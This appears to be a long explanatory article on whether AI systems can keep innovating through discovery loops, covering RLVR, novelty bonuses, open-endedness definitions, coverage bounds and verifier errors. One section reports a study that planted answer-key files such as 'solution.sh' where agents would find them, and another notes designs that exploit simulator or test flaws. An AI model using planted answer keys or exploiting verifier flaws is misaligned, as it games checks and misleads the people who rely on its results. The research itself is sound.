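# Can an AI system keep innovating by exploring beyond its training distribution and retraining on its successes?

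## The discovery loop and what "open-ended" means

A discovery loop trains an artificial intelligence (AI) system on its own successes. The system makes many attempts at a problem, including some that its earlier training makes unlikely. A check picks out the few that work, the system is trained on them, and the updated system makes the next attempts. AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016, improved in roughly this way. How far this process can go is unsettled. Each discovery may put others within reach, or the loop may exhaust the discoveries close to its starting point and then stop finding new ones.

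Writing faster programs is a plain example, because a computer can test a program and time it. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, trained language models to write correct, fast programs for programming-competition problems. The model wrote several candidate programs for each problem. Separate machines ran each candidate on correctness tests and on larger inputs that take longer to process, then ranked its running time against programs submitted by human competitors. Correct and fast candidates earned a high score, training made the model more likely to write programs like them, and the updated model wrote the next candidates. After 10,000 training steps, CWM, a 32-billion-parameter model, wrote a correct program within the fastest 30% of the human ranking on its first attempt for 30.9% of problems, compared with 13.7% when it was trained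 for correctness alone. Better algorithms, whose running time grows more slowly as the input grows, were still rarer among the model's programs than among the fastest human submissions (13% against 22%).

A complete discovery loop has five steps:

1. Exploration: the system produces varied attempts, some of them unlikely under its training.
2. Judging: a verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, sorts the attempts.
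3. Storage: an archive keeps past attempts, partial successes among them, so that new attempts can start from there.
4. Retraining: training makes the system more likely to produce attempts like the successful ones.
5. New problems: fresh tasks arrive once the present ones have nothing left to teach.

The Meta experiment included exploration, judging and retraining, but it had no archive to build on. The model had to write each program from scratch in a single attempt, without seeing how earlier versions had run. The experiment also had no source of new problems, since its 1,000 training problems came from human competitions and stayed the same throughout. A complete loop might keep a slow program with an unusual data structure because a later attempt could turn it into a fast one. A result that has little value in itself but leads to something valuable is called a stepping stone.

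### The working parts

Most models begin with supervised learning. *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) describes this as fitting a function to a finite, fixed set of examples, each pairing an input with the right output. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the output is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training distribution is the range of examples in the set and how often each kind appears.

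Such training produces a set of probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the training target as the relative frequency of a sequence of words among all passages of the same length. A high probability therefore means that a text is typical, not that it is correct. A brilliant program and a broken one can be equally improbable, so the discovery loop needs a verifier to tell them apart.

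The base model is the model before the loop starts to retrain it. A model is a policy in the sense that it assigns a probability to each possible action. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as a whole program or proof. *F-GRPO* (2026) defines a model's success probability on a problem as the chance that a single rollout is correct, and most calculations about exploration start from that probability.

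Reinforcement learning is the usual method of retraining. The system acts according to its policy and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected reward. When an automatic check supplies the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

The check can be a short formula. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, retrained OpenAI's GPT-5 to write kernels, the small programs that do the calculations on graphics processors. Their verifier gives zero to a kernel that fails to compile or produces a wrong result. A correct kernel receives σ(1 + speedup − 1.8), where the speedup is the running time of a standard compiler's version divided by that of the new kernel, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct kernel scores 0.55 if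 it is as fast as the compiler's version, 0.77 if it is twice as fast, and about 0.31 if it is very slow.

In this company study, the share of problems for which the model wrote a correct kernel on its first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%. The same method did little for smaller open models, whose reward soon stopped rising. Tehrani and colleagues explain that if nearly every rollout fails, nearly every reward is zero, and training has nothing to reinforce. The loop therefore depends on exploration finding some successes to retrain on.

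### Three meanings of "beyond the training distribution"

The phrase can mean that a result is improbable for the model, that it is unreachable (no realistic number of samples would produce it), or that it is unknown to people. Arguments about whether AI systems can innovate often switch between these meanings, although one can easily be true when another is false.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the standard output layer of a language model gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite text that the generation rules permit therefore has some chance of appearing, so strictly speaking none is unreachable. In practice, many are too improbable to appear in any feasible number of attempts. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then at least one of n independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)^n. When s is one in 10,000,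 the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 10,000 attempts and about 95% after 30,000. When s is one in a trillion, reaching 95% takes about three trillion attempts.

Wu and colleagues tested a base model and a retrained version on hard graph-colouring puzzles, in which neighbouring points of a network must receive different colours. The base model solved 12% of the puzzles on the first attempt, and the retrained version solved 96%. With 2,048 attempts per puzzle, both solved all of them, so retraining had made the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach.

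A model can also fail to reach a solution even when every part of it is familiar. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a five-step problem in which the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model completes all five with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.0024. The paper classes such a problem as practically unsolvable because this probability is below 0.023, a cut-off derived from seeing no success in 128 attempts. If the model got each step right 70% of the time, it would solve the problem about one time in six.

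The label "unsolvable" is too strong, because it applies only to a budget of 128 attempts. At a success probability of 0.0024, 128 attempts still have about a one-in-four chance of including a success, and roughly 1,230 attempts would raise that chance to 95%. Anyone who claims that a result lay outside a model's reach therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

Whether a system finds an answer depends on its search procedure as well as its budget. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a reliable work budget as the smallest amount of work that gives a chosen probability of success, and sets it at infinity where no finite amount is enough. It also notes that letting the input specify token choices may make an answer obtainable even if sampling is unlikely to produce it. Someone who steers the model can therefore obtain an answer that blind sampling would never find.

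Whether people already know a result is a separate question. *Nothing from Something* (2026) tested whether small language models trained on arithmetic without zero could postulate the missing number when new problems required it. The models had difficulty, although earlier training on ordinary language helped. Success would have been a discovery only for the model, since people already know about zero. Conversely, a system that can add will routinely produce a result unknown to people if it is given two thirty-digit numbers that nobody has ever added.

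Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, a winner of 18 world titles, was improbable and new to people but clearly reachable. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the developer's own account of the project, the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used and overturned long-standing beliefs about good play. AlphaGo found it by combining its policy with a search through possible continuations. Two games later, Lee played Move 78, which the same account also gives a 1 in 10,000 chance. Evidently, a move's low probability under a model doesn't mean that a person couldn't come up with it.

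### A definition by prediction

Researchers use "open-ended" as a loose name for processes that never stop producing new and interesting things. The term became prominent in the study of artificial life and biological evolution. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines "new" and "interesting" through two conditions on how well someone can predict what comes next.

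A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be programs, scientific papers or successive versions of a policy. An observer has seen the artifacts up to time t and uses them to predict the artifact at some later time T. Write L(t, T) for the expected error of that prediction, by a measure that the observer fixes in advance. The system is open-ended for this observer if and only if it meets both conditions:

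- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later T′ > T with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

A system is novel if, for an observer who has seen a fixed history of its artifacts, every artifact is eventually followed by a more surprising one. It is learnable if seeing more of the history always improves the observer's prediction of a given later artifact. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the papers in between makes each later one less surprising.

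The definition rightly excludes random noise. Someone watching a television that shows only static eventually learns that every pattern is equally likely. After that, no stretch of static is less predictable than any other, so the static is no longer novel. If a remote control keeps switching the television to a new and arbitrary kind of noise, the viewer may be surprised indefinitely, but the earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable.

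Measures of information that leave out the observer get this case wrong. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* (2026) notes that Shannon entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, rates pure noise as the most informative signal. The paper instead proposes rewarding a creating program by how much a second program's prediction error falls after limited learning from the output.

A system that repeats the same ten programs in rotation fails for a simpler reason. Once an observer notices the cycle, they can predict every later program exactly, so later programs can't be more surprising and a longer history can't improve the forecast. A system can therefore keep changing indefinitely without being open-ended, if it only cycles through a fixed set of strategies.

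AlphaGo is the main positive example. Hughes and colleagues treat the policies it produced during training as the artifacts. They argue that these policies were novel to expert players, who would seldom have chosen the winning moves, and learnable, because players could study those moves and improve.

The evidence for the second half comes from *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a later Go program, graded each move against the best alternative it could find. Move quality had changed little for 66 years, then rose markedly after 2016. Novel moves, meaning those that departed from all recorded games, also began to appear earlier in play. They scored 0.61 points below other moves on the study's quality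 index before the change and about 0.09 below afterwards.

Memorising the programs' moves does not explain all of this. Shin and colleagues found a similar rise among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. They also found improvement as late as moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a previously unrecorded position. However, the study supports learnability only indirectly, because it measured how well professionals played, while the definition concerns how well they could predict AlphaGo's next policy.

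### Why the verdict depends on the observer

A system can be open-ended for one observer and not for another. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs unpredictable but learns nothing from them, an engineering student finds them surprising and instructive, and an alien with a vast knowledge of aerospace understands them perfectly and is never surprised. In Go, an oracle that had the optimal strategy would find no novelty in any program's play. An average amateur would find plenty, but could no longer work out what to learn from it once the program became strong enough.

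An experiment can still test whether a system is open-ended once the observer and the measure of error are fixed, for instance by asking people to predict the system's next product. But the claim that a system is open-ended is incomplete unless it names the observer.

A claim that a system is open-ended should also state for how long. Hughes and colleagues call a system finitely open-ended if both conditions, novelty and learnability, hold up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, a DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They concede that their learnability condition is strict, since a single unhelpful artifact breaks it, and suggest a weaker version in which the prediction error only has to be unlikely to rise.

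Hughes and colleagues argue that a language model that is never retrained is not open-ended, because its training data are fixed and an observer able to model those data will eventually find nothing new in its output. They add that this argument no longer holds if the model is retrained on new data, including data from its own interactions. A discovery loop retrains the model in this way, so the argument doesn't apply to it, though the loop could still have limits for other reasons.

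### What "sustained" has to mean

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that a system could satisfy both conditions without getting better at anything, because an endless series of novel and learnable policies need not contain information that improves performance. They propose measuring useful information instead. They study the bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions whose average payoffs it has to discover. Their measure is the minimum information about the environment that an agent needs to reach a given level of payoff. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep raising its payoff so that this minimum grows in proportion to time.

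Most textbook bandit problems are not open-ended. With 1,000 possible actions, the useful information can never exceed about ten bits, because ten bits are enough to identify any one action. Having infinitely many actions does not help if their payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. Trying one action then gives no information about the next, so useful information grows at most with the logarithm of time.

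Zhu and Van Roy construct a bandit that passes. Each action combines components from an endless list. Every component has its own unknown value, and what the agent learns about one helps with every later action that includes it. Even there, an agent that considers only the first M components stalls at M bits, and a standard method that considers the whole list at once fails. The agent that succeeds increases the number of components it considers step by step. The result covers only bandits, and the designers had to supply the schedule for these increases. But it gives a precise reason to care whether discoveries connect, since an unlimited supply of unrelated novelties yields very little.

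For a claim of sustained innovation to be testable, three conditions must hold. Results must keep coming over many rounds of retraining, at a rate that an outsider can plot. Later results must build on earlier ones, which an experimenter can check by deleting the earlier discoveries and seeing whether the later ones become harder to reach. And people must not have to supply each new problem or method. This last condition matters because, as Jiang and colleagues explain, a system has nothing more to learn from a fixed challenge it can already solve, so somebody or something has to keep finding new ones. If a research team does that between rounds, the team is doing part of the innovating.

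By this standard AlphaGo does well within Go. Its policies improved over many rounds, each growing out of the last, and it gained ever stronger opponents without human help by playing against versions of itself. But people supplied the game, and nothing in the process led from Go to any other problem. The program-writing models of Chambon and colleagues also improved over thousands of training steps, but their list of problems never grew.

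A single record-breaking result does not meet the test. Suppose a system finds the fastest known program for some task. If the unchanged base model had a one in 10,000 chance of producing that program per attempt, 30,000 samples from it would very probably have included the program, with no retraining or accumulation. To show that the loop contributed something, its operators would have to show that finding this program made the next discovery easier.

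## How a system reaches actions it would rarely take

The rarer successes are, the more attempts a system needs to find one. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives realistic values for N. Its system samples 64 attempts at a time from a language model and up to 25,600 in a whole run.

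If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a successful answer on each attempt, a batch of 64 attempts has about a 0.6% chance of containing one, and the full run of 400 batches has about a 92% chance. On average, fewer than three of those batches would contain a success, and with a pass-or-fail verifier, the model would learn nothing from the rest.

Now take p = 10^-10. The full run has about a 2.6 in a million chance of finding the answer. An answer is this rare if it takes ten successive choices that each have a 10% chance. But if the system could test each choice before making the next, it would need about ten tries per choice, or 100 in all. More computing power can overcome odds of one in 10,000, but at one in ten billion the system has to make the unlikely choices more probable or find a way to make progress on part of the path.

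### Rewards for novelty

Reinforcement learning researchers first encountered this problem in mazes and video games, where an agent acting at random may never reach a reward. A common remedy is to add a novelty bonus to the task reward, so that the agent seeks out unfamiliar situations even when the task gives no reward.

The simplest bonus uses visit counts. Each time an agent visits situation s, it receives a bonus of c/√n(s), where c is a constant and n(s) is the number of visits so far, including the current one. The bonus is c on the first visit and c/10 on the hundredth. This works in a small maze. In a video game or a long text, nearly every situation differs from all earlier ones in some detail, so nearly every count stays at one and the bonus no longer favours some situations over others.

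Pathak and colleagues rewarded prediction error instead in 2017. The agent trains a second model to predict what will follow from an action, and it receives

bonus = ½‖φ(s′) − φ̂(s, a)‖²

where φ(s′) is a numerical summary of the next situation and φ̂(s, a) is the prediction made from the current situation s and the action a. As the agent gets to know a place, its predictions improve and the bonus there shrinks.

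The method fails if part of the environment is inherently random. Suppose the maze contains a television showing random black and white pixels, coded 0 and 1. The best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 every time, however long the predictor trains. The agent eventually gets no reward for exploring the corridors but still gets one for watching the television, so it stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Visit counts have the same weakness, because even 100 such pixels can form 2^100 patterns, so almost every screen counts as a first visit.

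Pathak and colleagues reduced the problem by training φ to keep only information that helps to infer the agent's own actions, which removes noise that the agent can't affect. This works less well if the agent holds the remote control, because the screen then carries information about its actions.

Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, has the agent predict the output of a network f, whose random weights never change, instead of the next situation. A second network f̂ learns to reproduce f's output for the situations the agent visits, and the bonus is the squared error ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖². The error is large in unfamiliar situations, where f̂ has had little training. Since f always gives the same output for the same input, f̂ can in principle learn to match it exactly, even when the next situation is unpredictable. However, a stream of images unlike any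 earlier ones could still keep the error high. *Seeking the Unfamiliar but Memorable* proposes rewarding the fall in prediction error, which avoids rewarding the agent for watching random static.

### Unlikely tokens in language models

The most direct way to get unusual output from a language model is to raise the sampling temperature T. Sampling at temperature T replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/T) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature above 1 shifts probability from likely tokens to unlikely ones.

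Raising the sampling temperature T makes bad tokens more likely along with good ones, and there are far more bad ones. Suppose the model gives its usual choice a probability of 97%, a promising alternative 2%, and each of 1,000 senseless tokens 0.001%, or 1% in total. At T = 1.5, the promising alternative rises to about 4.9%, but the senseless tokens together rise to about 31%. Over ten such choices, the chance of avoiding all senseless tokens falls from 90% to under 3%.

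Experiments with entropy bonuses, which reward a model during training for spreading its probability more evenly, support the same conclusion. Like a higher temperature, an entropy bonus favours unlikely tokens regardless of their quality, although it changes the model itself and temperature does not. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, averaged only 23.3% on five mathematics benchmarks when its RLVR training included such a bonus, against 48.6% with the standard method.

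The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each problem and compares them. An answer with reward R gets the advantage

A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

and training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it in answers with a negative one. This is hard on words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however", which often open a new line of reasoning. Many new lines fail, and training then penalises the opening word along with the actual mistake. Huang and colleagues found that under GRPO these words came to appear mainly where the model was already confident, and so seldom started an alternative.

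Their remedy protects unlikely words selectively. It rests on the observation that within the low-probability range, words like "wait" have a higher average probability than words that make no sense in context, such as "cost" in the middle of a proof. At each position the method discards every token whose probability is below 2% of the top token's. If the top token has a probability of 90%, the cut-off is 1.8%, so a "wait" at 3% survives and a "cost" at 0.1% does not. Rescaling the surviving probabilities gives a filtered distribution q. Training then adds a penalty proportional to

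Σ q(token) · log[q(token) / π(token)]

where π is the model's current policy. The penalty grows steeply if the model is about to abandon a token that q still contains. It applies only where the sampled token survived the filter, ranked among the least likely 1% of tokens in the training batch (0.5% for the larger model), and came from an answer with a negative advantage.

With this penalty, Qwen3-14B averaged 60.2% on the five benchmarks, compared with 57.4% for GRPO and 57.5% for the best rival method. On Qwen2.5-32B, the lead over the best rival was about one point. The method lost its lead when the model trained on slightly outdated samples instead of fresh ones from the current model, finishing just behind the best alternative at both sizes. Removing the filter made training collapse, and protecting the positions where the model was most uncertain, instead of the least likely tokens,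 did not help.

These results show better accuracy on problems with known answers, but they don't show that the system can discover anything new. The penalty preserves unlikely choices that the base model already offers. It can't introduce an option to which the model gave almost no probability, because the filter removes such tokens as noise.

In *ReLaX*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) encourage variety in a model's internal computation instead of in its words. They use a linear operator to approximate how the hidden state, the list of numbers in which the model represents the text so far, changes from token to token. They then measure how much the sizes of the operator's eigenvalues vary. Little variation indicates repetitive internal computation, so training rewards variation, but only in answers with a positive advantage. On seven benchmarks that combine images and text, their 7-billion-parameter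 model averaged 53.2, just above the previous best of 52.5 for models of that size. The margin over a rival exploration method was larger in text-only mathematics, at 4.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

### A curiosity bonus for writing programs

Feng and colleagues apply the prediction-error bonus to open problems, where the aim is to improve on the best known solution. One task is to place 26 circles in a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Their system takes an earlier program from an archive, has the model write 64 new versions, runs and scores them, and retrains the model on the results.

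They compare it with TTT-Discover, which also retrains a model on the one problem it is trying to solve but uses only the task score. Both systems weight an attempt with reward R by e^(βR), relative to the average of the other attempts in its batch. The exponential gives the best attempts most of the weight, so an idea that scores poorly because it needs more work may disappear before anyone finds out how good it could be.

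The bonus is meant to keep such ideas alive. A small network receives the model's hidden state and the token it has just chosen, and predicts the next hidden state. The error is

e = ½‖φ(actual next state) − predicted φ‖

where φ is again a learned summary. The system subtracts the average error for that round of training and divides by the standard deviation. It then applies the result only at tokens other than the model's top choice. An unlikely token that leads to a surprising state gains probability, and one that leads to a predictable state loses some. The weight of the bonus starts at 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the task, and declines during the run.

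The curiosity bonus improved the average result on five of the six mathematical tasks at every model size. On circle packing, it tied with TTT-Discover at 2.63598. The largest gain was on a matrix-construction task, where a 235-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.785 to 0.928. Most other gains in mathematics were small. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, for example, where lower values are better, the same model's result improved from 0.380918 to 0.380880. The bonus also raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by up to 10.8% on a biological task, removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Another retraining method, ThetaEvolve, did slightly better on one of that task's two datasets.

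As a baseline, drawing 25,600 samples from the unchanged 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.555 on the matrix task. Retraining on the task score alone raised the result to 0.581, and adding curiosity raised it to 0.605. All three methods nominally had the same number of attempts, so the improvement came from changing which programs the model was likely to write. However, the methods may have used different amounts of computing.

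The evidence that curiosity caused the gains is weaker than the scores suggest. Each score is an average of three runs, published without any measure of how much the runs varied. For most tasks, Feng and colleagues chose the bonus's weight using trials on those same tasks, and on some of them a weight of 0.8 did worse than no bonus. They report more varied programs with the bonus, but they measured variety by comparing the code's length, number of lines and characters, so two versions of one idea can count as different. No experiment isolates the effect of restricting the bonus to unlikely tokens.

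The noisy-TV problem may return here in another form. A senseless token is unlikely and can lead to a state that is hard to predict, so it could receive the bonus. Huang and colleagues found that their training collapsed without a lower limit on probability, but the curiosity bonus has no such limit and depends on the task score to remove nonsense. The bonus could also disappear entirely, because nothing in the training of φ prevents it from giving every state the same summary, which would reduce every error to zero.

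### Finding something useful and ignoring it

A system benefits from reaching an unusual situation only if it acts on what it finds there. Its chance of exploiting a find is the chance of seeing it multiplied by the chance of using it once seen. Exploration methods mostly address the chance of seeing it.

Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, measured the two factors separately by planting complete solutions where language-model agents would come across them. In two benchmarks of computer work, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench, they put a file named "solution.sh" in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution to the task.

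The agents usually saw the solution but often did not use it. On Terminal-Bench, they saw it in 79–81% of runs and opened or ran it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, every model saw the documentation in more than 90% of runs, but none called the command in more than about 6%. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

To test whether distrust explained why agents saw a solution and did not use it, Engländer and colleagues had another language model classify the agents' written reasoning in these runs. It found no case of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, gpt-oss-120b did not mention the solution in 97% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, it did not mention the solution in half of them, and in another 45% it mentioned the file without investigating. The classification covers only reasons that an agent wrote down, so it might miss a trained habit of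 avoiding answer keys. The agent was able to use the solution, since it found and ran the file in 95% of runs when the instructions told it to. A message asking it to reflect, sent when it discovered the solution, raised use from 37% to 53%.

Changing the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 had almost no effect on how often agents used planted solutions. More reasoning raised the use of these solutions on Terminal-Bench from 11% of runs at the lowest setting to 37% at the highest. Giving agents a dedicated file editor in addition to the command line improved their scores on SWE-Bench but made them less likely to use a solution they had seen. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with the editor fall back on a learned routine and examine their surroundings less.

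Training also affects whether an agent uses a solution it finds. The study compared two versions of Cohere's Command A Reasoning, one trained on AppWorld tasks and the other on a broader range of computer tasks. On the ordinary AppWorld benchmark, the specialised version solved more tasks at the first attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but slightly fewer within ten attempts (62.0% against 64.3%). When solutions were planted, it used one at least once in ten attempts on 27% of tasks, compared with 42% for the broader version. Three training schemes designed to make agents more attentive had no effect. Newer models have overtaken all those in the study, so the exact rates may be out of date. People building a discovery loop still have reason to measure how often an agent uses what it finds, because an agent that ignores a labelled solution will probably miss a subtler clue in an experimental result.

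### How coverage limits the search

Even a system that used everything it found would have to search for a long time if its base model almost never produced a good answer. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove a lower bound on the time such a search takes.

They compare the base model with an ideal policy, which maximises expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model. That divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, so β sets the price of departing from the base model. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio, over all prompts x and answers y, of

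π*(y | x) / π_base(y | x)

where π* is the ideal policy. If the ideal policy almost always gives an answer that the base model gives once in 10,000 attempts, C is about 10,000. A large coefficient therefore means poor coverage.

The penalty weight β also limits how much the ideal policy can change. If rewards range from 0 to 1, no answer can become more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the base model. At β = 0.1 that is a factor of about 22,000, so an answer that starts at 10^-10 would reach at most about two in a million. To learn such an answer, the loop has to allow much larger departures from the base model.

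The proof assumes that the ideal policy belongs to a simple family. Each answer has d numerical features, listed in φ, and each policy in the family has a list of adjustable weights, θ. The policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by e^(θ·φ/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This roughly corresponds to retraining only the last layer of a language model. The algorithm learns about answers only by sampling them, but it may sample from any policy in the family, including retrained versions of the base model.

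Under these conditions, an algorithm has to check at least an eighth of all possible answers with the verifier, or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smallest of C, e^(1/(2β)) and e^(β²d/2). Checking an eighth of the possible answers is impossible in practice for all but very short texts. When d is large, the number of samples needed therefore grows at least in proportion to C, until C reaches e^(1/(2β)).

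In the proof, only one answer is good, and the base model rarely produces it. A retrained policy is also unlikely to produce it unless its weights are already close to the correct ones. Retraining can't help until the algorithm has found the answer once. To find it, the algorithm can either search for those weights, which takes exponentially many tries as d grows, or sample the base model about C times.

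This worst-case result shows that some problems in the family are this hard, but not that any particular research problem is. The hard case also uses a single fixed prompt, so it doesn't describe a system that changes the model's likely answers by putting its own earlier results into new prompts.

Careful exploration can still reduce the number of verifier calls. Foster and colleagues present an algorithm that draws many pairs of answers from the base model but verifies a pair only if its features differ in a way that earlier checks haven't covered. It then fits a reward model to the results and uses it to select among further samples. The number of verifier calls doesn't depend on C, though the number of samples does. This makes the method useful when each check is a laboratory experiment and sampling takes little compute.

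They also prove that this selection during sampling matters. If a standard conjecture about computational difficulty holds, no algorithm that explores only by sampling from policies within the family can always keep both the number of checks and the running time manageable. So improving the training objective alone is not enough, at least for this family.

Multi-turn exploration, which explores in several steps, can greatly reduce the computation needed. What matters then is the largest ratio between the probabilities that the ideal policy and the base model give a single token, given the text before it. If the ideal policy makes each token at most twice as likely as the base model does, the ratio for a 40-token answer can still reach 2^40, or about a trillion. The running time of an algorithm that explores token by token depends on the 2 instead of the trillion. The algorithm works backwards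 from the end of the answer, estimating at each position which continuations lead to high reward. The verifier still scores only complete answers.

The algorithm must be able to return to an earlier point and try another continuation. This is easy with text, because the model can start again from the same opening words. Go-Explore, an algorithm best known for solving hard video games, also depends on returning to promising places. A stronger requirement is that the ideal policy fit the same simple form at every token, which a simple rule for rewarding whole answers does not guarantee. Foster and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept, and the algorithm's running time grows much faster with the other quantities than their whole-answer algorithm's does.

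### Sampling rare movements and repairing them

*Guided Discovery of New Behaviors using Diffusion Policies* (Yu, Sanokowski and Khadiv, 2026) describes a robot-learning method that steers sampling towards rare behaviour and then repairs the results, rather than only selecting among ordinary samples. The method starts with a diffusion policy trained on demonstrations of successful movements. The policy generates a short series of movements by starting from random numbers and removing noise step by step, much as image generators do. When trained on few demonstrations, it usually repeats the most common way of doing a task.

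At every step, the policy's network indicates how the current sample should change to become more typical. A large correction suggests an unusual movement. The rare-behaviour sampler measures the squared size d of this correction and adds the penalty

Φ(d) = (d*/d)^a − (a/b)(d*/d)^b + (a/b − 1), with a > b > 0

The penalty is zero at the target size d*. It grows without limit as movements become more ordinary, but levels off as they become stranger. The sampler also weights and resamples a batch of candidates to correct the bias that steering alone would introduce.

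Yu and colleagues call a movement "frontier" if it is more unusual than 90% to 98.5% of the policy's ordinary samples. Ordinary sampling produced frontier movements 5% of the time, while the steered sampler produced them 59% of the time without exceeding the upper limit. Generating extra candidates and keeping the rare ones produced them 55% of the time, but 8% of the movements it kept exceeded the limit.

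Many rare movements don't quite work, so a repair step tries variations of each one in a simulator and adjusts the movement towards the variations that perform best. Repaired movements that complete the task are added to the training data, the policy trains on the larger set, and the process can repeat. In one test, every demonstration showed a right turn, although a left turn earned the same reward. The method found the left turn, while two methods that trained on the task reward alone kept turning right.

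Yu and colleagues then tested it on eight simulated manipulation tasks, and removed the sampler and the repair step in turn:

| Version | Success rate | Variety of successful behaviour | Added rare successes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original policy | 0.779 | 0.656 | 0.065 |
| Full method | 0.883 | 0.664 | 0.100 |
| Without rare-behaviour sampler | 0.857 | 0.153 | 0.067 |
| Without repair | 0.778 | 0.265 | 0.042 |

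The last two columns are scores between 0 and 1. Repair accounts for most of the improvement in success, since the version without the rare-behaviour sampler still reached 0.857. But that version lost most of its variety because it repaired and retrained on common movements. The version without repair did not improve success and added fewer rare successes than the original policy already had. The method needs both the sampler and repair, although the score for rare successes varied so much between tasks (a standard deviation of 0.150 around an average of 0.100) that its exact size means little.

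Some of the new behaviours are clearly different ways of doing the task. In one, the robot flips a cube into a new position before grasping it. In another, it releases a tool in mid-air towards the hook where it should hang. Yu and colleagues successfully replayed selected movements on a real robot.

Yu and colleagues ran a second round on only three of the eight tasks, applying the sampler to the retrained policy. To measure novelty, they took the middle 90% of the first round's rare behaviours and counted how many second-round behaviours fell outside that range. If nothing had changed, about 10% would have fallen outside it. On the can-pickup task, 99.5% did, and the success rate rose from 94.7% to 99.8%. On the tool-hanging task, 16% did, and success rose from 63.0% to 68.2%. On a task where two robot arms had to pass an object between them, only 6% did, and success barely changed. So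 only the can task clearly produced new behaviour in the second round. They leave open whether further rounds would stop producing new movements, or would produce movements too strange to repair.

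## How the loop decides what counts as a success

A simulator scored every repaired movement, so Yu and colleagues could keep the ones that worked. A discovery loop depends on such selection because a model that trains on a large, unfiltered sample of its own output, drawn at temperature 1, does not change on average. It already predicts that output as well as any model could. The loop therefore learns from its attempts only through the verifier's decisions about which to keep.

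### What each kind of verifier can check

| Verifier | What acceptance establishes | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The proof establishes the formal statement | The statement differs from the intended problem |
| Program tests | The program works on the tested inputs | The program fails on other inputs |
| Simulator | The design works under the simulator's equations | The design relies on a flaw in those equations |
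| Physical experiment | The effect appeared in the measurements | Chance or faulty measurement produced the effect |
| Majority vote | The model gives this answer most often | The model repeats a mistake, or a rare correct answer loses |
| Model as judge | Another model approves of the answer | The answer looks good but is wrong |

Formal proof comes closest to certainty. Lean, a widely used proof checker, tests every step of a proof written in its own language, but a person or a program must first translate the problem into that language, and the translation can be wrong. For example, a mistranslation could produce a theorem about all numbers that are both greater than five and less than three, which is easy to prove because there are no such numbers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors. One of the audits it describes reported 4,833 findings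 in five formal benchmarks, 398 of them mechanically proven. They ranged from empty statements like the example above to statements that nobody could prove.

Program tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to include. When researchers used 80 times as many tests for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, measured success rates fell by as much as 28.9%.

A simulator can score a robot's movement quickly, but if it models friction badly, a grip that depends on the mistake will score well in simulation and drop the object in reality. Replaying movements on a real robot, as Yu and colleagues did, can expose such errors. Physical experiments avoid simulator errors, but they are slow and their measurements vary by chance, so a one-sided test at the usual 5% level passes about 1 in 20 treatments that do nothing.

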